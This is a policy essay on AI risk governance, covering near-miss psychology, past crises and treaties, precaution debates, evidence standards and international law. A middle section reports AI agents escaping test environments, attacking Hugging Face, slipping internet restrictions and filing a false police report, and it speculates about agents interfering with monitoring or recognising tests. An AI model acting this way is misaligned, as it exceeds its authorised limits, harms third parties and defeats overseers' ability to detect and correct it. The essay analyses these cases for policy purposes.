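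Near misses are also easier to notice in aviation, an advantage that would be hard to copy in AI. The United crew knew how close they had come to the ground. An AI company may not know that its agents have left a test environment unless its monitoring works, and a capable agent might interfere with that monitoring.

### Near misses that make people feel safer

People who know about a near miss can still draw the wrong lesson from it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers tend to count near misses as successes and therefore feel safer after them.

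In their first experiment, students and people working for NASA and its contractors read about the manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners under time pressure. The story had three possible endings, but the manager's decisions were the same in each. In one, the mission succeeded. In another, a design fault appeared, but the spacecraft happened to be in a position that let it keep working. In the third, the same fault appeared and the spacecraft was lost because its position was unlucky. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated the manager who lost the spacecraft clearly lower.

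In the second set of experiments, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through an expected dust storm, which might wreck it, or to stop and lose time. Everyone received data on failures, but Dillon and Tinsley also gave one group a paragraph about near misses, in which the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. That group was more likely to drive on.

Some of this relief could be reasonable. Suppose a driver thinks the chance of wrecking the rover in a storm is equally likely to be 40 per cent or 10 per cent, which averages to 25 per cent. After three storms without damage, the lower figure becomes more plausible and the average falls to about 17 per cent. But if the driver already knows that the risk is 40 per cent, three storms without damage should not change the estimate. The rover had a 22 per cent chance of getting through all three undamaged, and the fourth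 storm is as dangerous as the first. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating and concluded that it did not explain their results. People felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied how people respond to near misses, using hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened took more risk afterwards, while people who saw it as a disaster that had almost happened took more precautions. The way a near miss is described can therefore affect whether people treat it as a warning.

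All these participants faced imaginary hazards, and a government with advisers and a budget may behave differently. But there is some evidence from real life. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 in which people who had escaped flood damage by luck later let their insurance lapse. At NASA, pieces of insulating foam had hit the space shuttle on many flights without destroying it, and managers came to treat this as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

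After an AI incident, investigators can guard against this by asking which safeguards failed instead of how much damage resulted. Suppose a developer believes that its test environment fails once in 1,000 tests and that its monitoring misses one escape in 100. If these failures are independent, it should expect one unnoticed escape in 100,000 tests. If it then finds that the environment actually fails once in 50 tests, the expected rate rises to one in 5,000, even if no escape has hurt anyone.

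### When a crisis led to an international agreement

Governments' responses to warnings are harder to study because crises large enough to test them are rare. Comparisons usually include Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 and the COVID-19 pandemic.

Many governments studied the accident at Three Mile Island, but it led to no treaty. No other country had suffered harm, and the failures looked like ones the United States could fix by itself. The accident did lead the American nuclear industry to found an institute in December 1979 to inspect its members' plants and compare their performance. After Chernobyl, nuclear companies around the world used the institute as a model for an international association.

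Governments agreed on the notification convention quickly after Chernobyl largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency already employed people who understood both reactors and treaties. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to join a new body. The severity of the accident alone doesn't explain the agreement, because the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same maximum rating on the international scale of nuclear accidents, but governments responded with a non-binding action plan.

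The record on disease is similarly mixed. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, experts called for better international coordination, but governments concluded no new binding agreement. COVID-19 was a much larger shock, and in December 2021 the WHO's members decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They adopted one in May 2025, after the United States had left the talks. The agreement gives no one the power to enforce it, and the negotiators put off the rules on sharing dangerous pathogens. Governments also disagreed about whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory, which made it harder to agree on what should change.

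These cases suggest that a treaty is more likely if a trusted international body already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align, and a remedy is ready. Nearly all of these conditions held for the ozone negotiators when scientists found the hole.

Four cases are too few to show that any of these conditions is essential. The cases are also famous partly because of what followed. The conditions overlap too. For example, governments are more likely to find that their interests agree once a company has invented a cheap remedy. The list gives some idea of what to look for in an AI incident, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a forecast.

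### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. AI agents running on these models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data, though nobody was hurt. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and gained access to five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which draws on a report by NBC News.

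OpenAI has said that it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other people's computers. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, there was a smaller warning before the attack, and nobody acted on it.

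Other companies had similar failures. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, so the public heard about these earlier intrusions only after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic later disclosed that one of its models had sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police in July, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026).

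OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July and published a detailed report in August. According to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*, it adopted a policy on 16 September of disclosing incidents even when it was unsure whether they mattered. But California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and SGGP reports it had made only 27 of these cases public. On those figures, outsiders could have studied at most about a third of them.

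### Four readings of one attack

OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" for the world. It described the incident as evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and do dangerous things nobody told them to do.

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, rejected what he called science-fiction fantasies about rogue AI. He blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety and called the attack a predictable result. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, went further, saying in September that records showed the systems had been following instructions and had not acted on their own.

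Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, cited recent warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence when he opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Andrea Miotti, who campaigns against superintelligent AI, wanted governments to ban it immediately instead of waiting for another warning (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

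These readings lead to different remedies. If the cause was carelessness at one company, a court can order better test environments and stronger monitoring. If capable agents tend to find ways around the restrictions people set, the same order might only delay the next escape, and governments would need to limit the models themselves. Both explanations could be partly right, since a careless company can release a dangerous model, and Bonta himself warns in the lawsuit that these models behave unpredictably and can deceive people.

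Ferguson's point is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent told to do well in a test can still do something nobody wanted along the way. Whether or not this is called rogue behaviour, OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face and did not stop them.

### What the companies agreed to do

The companies acted first. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Both resumed work after adding safeguards, according to Scribner (2026) in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*.

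On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI announced a second, broader pause and later shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The company was evidently willing to lose time and money. But a safeguard had failed again within weeks of the first pause, and in both cases OpenAI itself decided what to stop and when it was safe to resume.

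The companies recognised that acting alone was not enough. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to create a coordinated way to slow risky jumps in capability. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

On 29 September President Donald Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company. It covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

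The signatories set themselves deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each will hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models by the end of 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

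An outside auditor could be an improvement, because OpenAI apparently needed an outsider to tell it about the July attack. How much an auditor would help depends largely on what it may see and whether it can publish its findings. The accord has no legal force, so a signatory that missed a deadline or ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment but no penalty under it. The accord also doesn't cover companies that didn't sign.

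### What governments could compel

The federal government had already taken stronger action than this. Scribner reports that in June 2026, a month before the attack, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. It later let Mythos return in a limited form with added safeguards. The order was binding and took effect quickly, but it applied only to those two models. In September there was still no mandatory national framework for AI companies.

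After July, most official actions were investigations. Senator Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). A coalition of 15 states also demanded information (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Letters like these put pressure on a company but, unlike a subpoena, don't legally require it to respond.

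The FTC's investigation carries more legal weight. The agency confirmed on 30 September that it was examining the risks that AI companies posed to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It had announced no formal action against either company by 4 November. The FTC can go to court if a company refuses to answer, but answering doesn't oblige the company to make its next test safer.

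California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, could lead to such an obligation. The state sued under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that endangers or interferes with the whole community). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The requested order resembles Shavell's example of the ferocious dogs because it is meant to prevent future injuries. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company had found, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports.

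Two days later Arizona announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". The investigation may never lead to charges. If California wins, the order will bind only OpenAI, though other companies might change their behaviour to avoid similar suits.

The lawsuits may also affect what companies disclose. OpenAI's admission about the 80 incidents now appears in a complaint against it, and another developer might conclude that it is safer not to count its own. California answers that OpenAI withheld most of the details anyway. A clear legal duty to report would largely remove the choice of whether to disclose. A federal task force that Ferguson co-chairs has moved toward such a duty by ordering all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae. The order requires reports earlier than California's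 SB 53, which usually requires them only after an injury, but it isn't clear what penalty a company would face for ignoring it.

The attack met some of the conditions that helped produce past treaties. Investigators identified OpenAI's agents as the attackers within days, whereas governments still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. California alleges that OpenAI's agents later gained access to foreign government databases containing health information, so the harm may have crossed borders. But AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and American officials fear that strict rules would help China. The two countries agreed in September to hold talks on AI, which is a much smaller step than a treaty. By the December meeting, nearly five months had passed since the attack, about as long as governments took to adopt the notification convention after Chernobyl. Chernobyl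 was a far worse disaster, so the comparison would be unfair as a criticism of the officials involved, but it suggests that an incident this small may not be enough to produce a treaty.

In September, Congress had several bills before it, including one on rogue AI agents and a proposal for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Later in the year, the Government Accountability Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, reported on its covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Within 12 hours, all four had produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. OpenAI said the test had used an older version of ChatGPT. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the study, called for legislation and planned hearings in the new Congress, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*.

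Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, with Democrats in control of both houses and able to issue subpoenas. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months AI might be capable of leading a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. His forecast may be wrong, but if it is right, the new Congress will have about two to eight months to pass a law and put it into effect, and Trump would have to sign it or both houses would have to override his veto.

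## The case for constraint before harm, and the case against

Any law that Congress passes in those months will rest on tests, forecasts and a few escapes in which nobody died. Whether that evidence is enough depends partly on how likely a terminal harm is, which nobody knows, and partly on how a government should choose when it doesn't know. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued about such choices for fifty years, mostly over forests, chemicals and the climate.

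### The value of keeping a choice open

The classic economic argument for constraint before harm comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They imagined officials deciding whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. The officials don't yet know what the forest is worth, and nobody can restore it after it is logged. Arrow and Fisher argued that the officials should count the loss of future choice against logging.

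A two-period example shows how large that cost can be. Suppose the government could sell the timber today for $50 million, or in ten years for the equivalent of $40 million. The standing forest will be worth either $90 million or nothing, with equal probability. That averages $45 million, so a government that compares this average with the $50 million sale price will log today. But suppose it will learn the forest's value within ten years. If it waits, it can keep a forest worth $90 million or sell the timber from a worthless one for $40 million. That averages $65 million, which is $15 million more than it would get by logging today.

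If the government waited and learned nothing, the forest would be worth $45 million on average, and logging at the start would have been better. The chance to learn is worth the other $20 million. Economists call this the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Fisher later set out three conditions for this extra value. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, the uncertainty must be likely to shrink with time, and at least one of the choices must be irreversible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes these conditions in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) and applies them mainly to climate change. Advanced AI clearly meets the condition about uncertainty, and it meets the one about irreversibility if a model could permanently escape human control.

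It is less clear that people would learn what they need to know by waiting. Someone can learn what a forest is worth by watching who visits it, but may have to dig to learn whether there is gold under it. The economist Myrick Freeman pointed out in 1984 that when the information comes only from development, option value can be a reason to develop a little instead of waiting. Researchers can learn a good deal about AI from existing models, but if the dangerous behaviour appears only in more capable systems, they might not discover it during a pause at today's level, however long it lasted.

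A government can also pay now to make later action easier, without stopping anything. The American judge Richard Posner defended modest cuts in greenhouse gases because they would make it cheaper to slow global warming later. The equivalent for AI might be a reliable way to count advanced chips and check what companies use them for. It would be fairly cheap, and useful if governments later decided on a halt.

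### When the worst case should decide

Option value tells a government to pay something to avoid an irreversible loss, but not how much. The precautionary principle, in its mildest form, gives even less guidance. It removes scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but doesn't say which measures to take. At the other extreme, a strict version would ban an activity until somebody proved it safe, which is roughly what Wildavsky objected to. (The legal status of the principle is a separate matter from whether it is a sensible way to decide.)

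Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, proposed a middle position, with special precautions against catastrophic worst cases. His first reason is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a huge loss. A one in 100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, but many people would hear "one in 100,000" and dismiss the risk. His second is that politicians have a reason to delay when the costs come now and the benefits come long after they have left office. His third is the difference between risk, where people can give each outcome a probability, and uncertainty, where they can't.

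This version takes costs into account, so it is easier to defend than a ban on everything unproven. But it works best when people can estimate probabilities. When they can't, some philosophers recommend a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is absurd as a general rule. Someone who followed it would never cross a road to collect a prize, because the worst outcome of crossing is death.

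The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when the maximin rule makes sense. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he took three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. The people choosing must have no reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that imagining a disaster isn't enough to justify using maximin.

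Extinction is as unacceptable as an outcome can be, and there are no reliable probabilities for it. The condition that people care little about the gains they would forgo is much harder to meet. A healthy person with a good income might be content without more powerful AI, but someone with a fatal illness that AI might help to cure could gain a great deal. The cautious option must also guarantee a tolerable minimum, but a world that halts AI could still suffer a pandemic or a nuclear war.

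Requiring outcomes to be realistic also means making some judgement of their probability, which the rule was designed to avoid. Rough judgements may be enough, since people can often tell a credible danger from a fanciful one without putting a number on either.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people may gamble with what is theirs, but that nobody may stake the existence of humanity, whatever the odds, because future generations have not agreed to the bet and humanity has a duty to continue. When experts disagree about a technology that could threaten humanity's existence, he wanted governments to give more weight to the gloomy forecast than to the hopeful one.

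This explains why extinction seems worse than a very large financial loss. But it can guide a choice only if some option carries no risk of extinction. If halting AI carries a one in 10,000 risk of extinction and continuing carries a one in 100 risk, a flat prohibition rules out both, and a government would have to compare the odds. Jonas also wondered whether an authoritarian state might impose the necessary sacrifices more easily than a democracy, the kind of suggestion that worries critics of precaution.

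### How safe a reactor has to be

Nuclear regulators have turned precaution into numbers. A company that wants to run a reactor must prove that it is safe enough, and the state decides what "safe enough" means. According to Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, American operators must show that the risk of damage to the reactor core is below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and that the risk of a large radioactive release is below one in a million. They give a French limit for core damage ten times stricter than the American one. (The American figures are strictly goals that guide the regulator, while most of the binding rules concern design and operation.)

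Britain relies less on fixed numbers. Operators must reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth, and they must justify stopping there. Cost therefore still matters even when the burden of proof shifts to the operator.

If each of the world's 400 or so reactors had a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, there would be one damaged core about every 25 years. At least five power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. This record is a reason to treat the calculations with some caution, but it doesn't show that a modern plant misses its target, because many of these reactors were old designs.

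Engineers calculate such risks by combining the failure rates of parts, which can make a plant look safer than it is if the failures are not independent. At Fukushima, one tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators.

AI developers don't have even this imperfect method. Nobody has failure rates for the parts of a neural network, and there is no accepted way to calculate a model's chance of escaping control from its design. A developer could not prove that the risk was below one in a million, so the nuclear rule would amount to a ban until the science improved. People who want a halt think this is the right result, because a company shouldn't build a product if it can't show that the product won't kill everyone. Their opponents answer that no company could meet the standard even if its product were perfectly safe.

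A limit of one in a million per year may also be too lax for a terminal harm, because with 8 billion people at risk it still allows 8,000 expected deaths a year.

### What a year's delay would have to achieve

Instead of asking for proof of safety, a government could compare the cost of delay with the harm it might prevent. Suppose that delaying the most advanced AI by a year would cost the world $2 trillion in lost output. At $10 million a life, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. Delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by

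$2 trillion ÷ $80 quadrillion = 0.000025,

which is 0.0025 percentage points, or one in 40,000. If the risk were 1 per cent to begin with, the year would have to remove only one 400th of it.

The result depends on the figures used. If a life is valued at $10,000, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points. Delay might also lead directly to deaths. If 3 million people died during the year whom AI-assisted medicine would have saved, the delay would have to lower the risk by 3 million in 8 billion, or 0.0375 percentage points, to make up for those deaths alone. That is 15 times the original figure but still small.

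One reason to distrust such a calculation is that it can seem just as decisive for any other catastrophe someone puts into the formula. A campaigner who fears that radio messages will attract hostile aliens could claim that silence lowers the risk of extinction by one in 40,000, and nobody could prove otherwise. If governments spent $2 trillion on each of 60 such fears, the total would be about as much as the world produces in a year.

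Bostrom gave an extreme version of this problem in his 2009 story *Pascal's Mugging*. An unarmed mugger promises the philosopher Pascal a fantastic reward tomorrow if he hands over his wallet today. Pascal doubts him, but the mugger can always increase the reward until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes the trade look worthwhile. Counting future generations in the value of preventing extinction has a similar effect. With a trillion future people valued at $10 million each, the break-even point for a year's delay would fall to about one in five million.

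Nobody can measure changes this small, either. It would take about 120,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly risk was below 0.0025 per cent. Expert estimates are also too imprecise. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median for forecasters with strong records was 0.38 per cent. The gap between the two medians is about 1,000 times the change that would justify the delay.

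The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is meaningless to estimate these probabilities because, as they wrote in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". If they are right, we also can't be confident that the risk is tiny. Most people who want a delay think the danger is substantial, not one in a million, and can describe how it might come about, which distinguishes them from Pascal's mugger.

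The harder problem is that nobody knows whether a delay would lower or raise the risk. Researchers might use the year to find better ways to control AI. But if only careful developers stopped, the delay could raise the risk, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause. The break-even formula can't settle this, because it is based on the assumption that delay lowers the risk and deals only with how much.

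### The risks of holding back

Sunstein (2003) makes a more general objection, repeated in his later essays, that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government worried about climate change might build nuclear plants, as China has done, but the principle would also apply to the risks of those plants. Germany closed its reactors after Fukushima and burned more coal than it would have otherwise. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

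The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* replies that the risks on each side are often unequal. Saving energy, for instance, would avoid the need for some offshore oil wells without creating any comparable danger. A principle limited to terminal harm avoids much of the paralysis for the same reason, because delaying a medicine is a terrible loss for the people who needed it but leaves others able to correct the mistake. But if advanced AI would help stop an engineered pandemic that might otherwise kill everyone, both allowing and constraining it risk terminal harm, and a government must estimate which harm is more likely.

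Constraining AI before it causes harm can mean losing benefits, and those losses matter even if society survives them. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, published by the free-market R Street Institute, defends a general freedom to develop AI without asking permission first. He argues that refusing this freedom keeps some products from ever appearing, raises prices, reduces jobs and slows growth. Like Wildavsky, he also objects to the loss of trial and error, which he thinks regulation cut short in nuclear power and advanced aviation. He accepts that some uses, such as automated policing with facial recognition, may need precaution.

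Rules made before harm can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. A $5 million safety assessment is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 25 per cent for one that earns $20 million. When Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, some smaller developers suspected that he wanted to keep them out. A law can exempt small companies, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold for most duties, but the exemption works only as long as they can't build dangerous models.

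Controls would also give governments new powers. Thierer warns that worldwide controls could lead to mass surveillance, or even to war if states used force to impose them. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Supporters of milder controls answer that inspectors would need to watch a few hundred large data centres, not ordinary people. That is plausible now, but if the computing power needed for a given model halved every year, a developer would need about a thousandth as much after ten years, and inspectors would have to look in far more places.

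In the worst case, the remedy could itself be a terminal harm. A world government with complete control over computing might use that control to make opposition impossible, and then nobody could correct the mistake of creating it. This possibility is remote, but people who argue for constraint because of remote risks can't dismiss it for that reason.

### Whether a ban can be undone

Much of the case for restraint rests on the idea that deaths, unlike a government ban, can't be reversed. Scientists have held back research as a precaution before. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, after a pause of about seven months, researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume.

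Other bans have proved much harder to remove. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, mainly because of the noise. President Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025, 52 years later. Congress or the aviation agency could have changed the rule at any time, but with no aircraft to fly, there was little industry to ask for a change.

Sunstein points out that precautions cause irreversible losses of their own. Money and time spent on equipment that has only one use can't be recovered. He concludes that officials usually face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and that they have to compare the size and likelihood of the losses on each side. In his view, this comparison favoured stronger action on climate change.

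A pause in AI training could also end in a sudden jump in capability. If companies kept buying chips during the pause and their total computing power doubled every year, then after three years a developer could train a model with eight times the computing power it had when the pause began. People would have had fewer intermediate models to learn from. The pause would be safer to lift if it also limited chips, or if governments raised the limit on training in small steps.

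A mistaken ban therefore does more damage than its supporters sometimes admit, and it could last for decades. Unlike terminal harm, it can still be reversed, provided that it leaves courts, elections and critics in place. An expiry date would help, because the ban would then end unless legislators voted to keep it.

### Resilience instead of restraint

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and people adopt new tools slowly even when inventors work fast. They call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether it is zero but further research or observation could settle the question. They put catastrophic loss of control in this category and oppose drastic government measures against it.

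Their main objection is that such measures could make other dangers worse. If governments let only a few companies build powerful models, everyone comes to depend on those companies, and one theft or failure could affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, with defences spread across many organisations. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email may be unable to detect whether the sender is a criminal, but an email provider can look for suspicious links, and a bank can delay an unusual payment.

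This is good advice for most harms from AI, and several of the measures they support take effect before a disaster, including incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Defences against cyberattacks and pandemics would be valuable whether the danger came from a criminal, a government or an AI system. But a terminal harm leaves no survivors to recover, so resilience can help only by stopping a smaller failure from growing into one.

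People who favour resilience and people who want a halt therefore disagree partly about facts. Resilience has time to work if AI spreads slowly and its failures stay limited, but defences such as a bank's fraud department would be of little use if a single system could overpower its makers soon after training. The escapes of 2026 make loss of control less speculative than it was when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, although people contained the agents with fairly ordinary methods.

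### The dispute over evidence

Much of the recent argument has been about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers asked for a "high evidentiary standard" before any "highly committal" policy. They wanted research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do without it. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, similarly wanted to keep to existing rules until people understood how AI's risks differed from those of other computer systems.

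In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) admit that the demand for evidence before regulation sounds unanswerable, and they don't object to evidence itself. They argue that waiting for it can make it harder to get, because companies hold much of it and choose what to release. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it, so outside researchers couldn't learn much from the failure.

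Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses about engineers who report possible design faults by email, because an opposing lawyer could later show the emails to a jury. A government that waits for documents proving a danger is therefore waiting for the kind of document that lawyers have told engineers not to write.

Some effects are hard to measure even when everyone is honest. For example, researchers can easily check whether a model insults a particular group, but subtler prejudices in how it describes people are much harder to detect. There is no data on an unprecedented accident until it happens. Earlier successes can also be misleading, as they were at NASA before the losses of *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003.

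Casper and colleagues also think that industries use calls for more research to delay regulation. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They add that five of the 17 researchers who called for evidence-based policy had company ties that their article did not list. The article later carried a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name them.

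These ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect. By 1965 researchers had studied large numbers of smokers who had died, and the industry was disputing existing evidence. There are no such cases to study for a terminal harm from AI. Climate change is a closer match, since scientists had to warn of damage they could not yet fully observe.

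The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what a company may do with its AI systems, and process rules, which govern how the company does its work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Scientific ignorance can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels produce information.

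Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives of this kind. Developers would register their most advanced systems, document their security and shutdown procedures, let outsiders assess the risks, and report serious incidents. Courts could compare developers' safety documents, making it harder for a company with a careless plan to claim that it had followed normal practice. As of February 2025, by the paper's count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one.

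Critics could object that information gathered this way will lead to stricter rules later. The paper's answer is that this would happen only if legislators found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. The claim that a mistaken process rule does little harm beyond extra paperwork is less convincing. An outside risk assessment could take months, and if no company dared to release a model without a favourable one, the assessment would work much like a licence.

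Since then the two camps have moved closer together. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on frontier AI. Fei-Fei Li, who had signed the 2024 call for evidence, co-led the group. Its June 2025 report recommended publishing safety information, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, and SB 53 includes versions of all three. These are process rules, and California adopted them without waiting for a disaster. But they don't let the state stop a dangerous model, so they help against a terminal harm only if someone with the power to act reads the reports in time.

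### Evidence short of harm

Casper and colleagues would require no evidence of a particular danger before adopting process rules, since the purpose of these rules is to find out whether there is one. They set a higher standard of evidence for limits on what companies may build. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing such limits, but not that it always does, and they don't say what finding would be enough to justify imposing them.

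People who ask for evidence of marginal risk could in principle accept an experiment. Researchers could give two groups of volunteers the same harmless laboratory task, chosen because it uses some of the skills needed to make a biological weapon, and let only one group consult an AI model. If that group did far better, researchers would have evidence that the model adds to the danger, and nobody would have had to make a weapon. This approach fits loss of control poorly because there is no obvious baseline. Ordinary software does not look for ways around its operators' restrictions, so almost any success by an AI agent at doing so would count as an increase in risk.

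The experts who advised Newsom wrote that evidence should include simulations, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with other technologies, as well as harm already observed. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of a speculative risk, research can also show that a danger is real. If an agent repeatedly resisted shutdown in a well-designed test, the result would be relevant under either approach, although Narayanan and Kapoor would probably want to know whether ordinary security could have contained the agent.

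Under Gardiner's rule, a credible account of how the catastrophe could happen would be enough to justify restraint, but only if that restraint left people with a future they could accept. Jonas would require even less when humanity's existence was at stake, but neither he nor Gardiner gives governments a test that a company could pass.

It might be easier to agree on a response before anyone knows the test result. Bommasani and his colleagues proposed a blueprint for matching policies to different conditions, but Casper and colleagues found it too vague to use. A legislature could make it more specific with a rule such as this: if outside testers find that a model can copy itself out of a sealed network in more than 1% of attempts, nobody may train a more powerful model until the testers understand why. Companies would know the standard in advance, and the ban would be based on an observed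 failure that had hurt nobody. The rule would not help if the model recognised the test and did not copy itself out.

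## What international law requires before harm occurs

A national rule like this would bind only the companies in one country, and a catastrophe that began elsewhere could still reach everyone. International law has dealt with smaller cross-border dangers since the 1930s, when fumes from a Canadian smelter were damaging land in the United States. That dispute led to the duty of prevention, which requires every state to prevent significant harm to the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control.

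The duty belongs to customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe they are legally required to. These rules apply even to states that have signed no treaty on the subject. Foster's *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* gives the example of the United States, which would still have customary duties on climate change after leaving the Paris Agreement.

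For a long time it was unclear whether a state could break the duty of prevention before anyone suffered harm. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, came close to settling this in an opinion on climate change. The official text, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (UN General Assembly, 2025), traces the duty back to the Trail Smelter case.

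### The smelter at Trail

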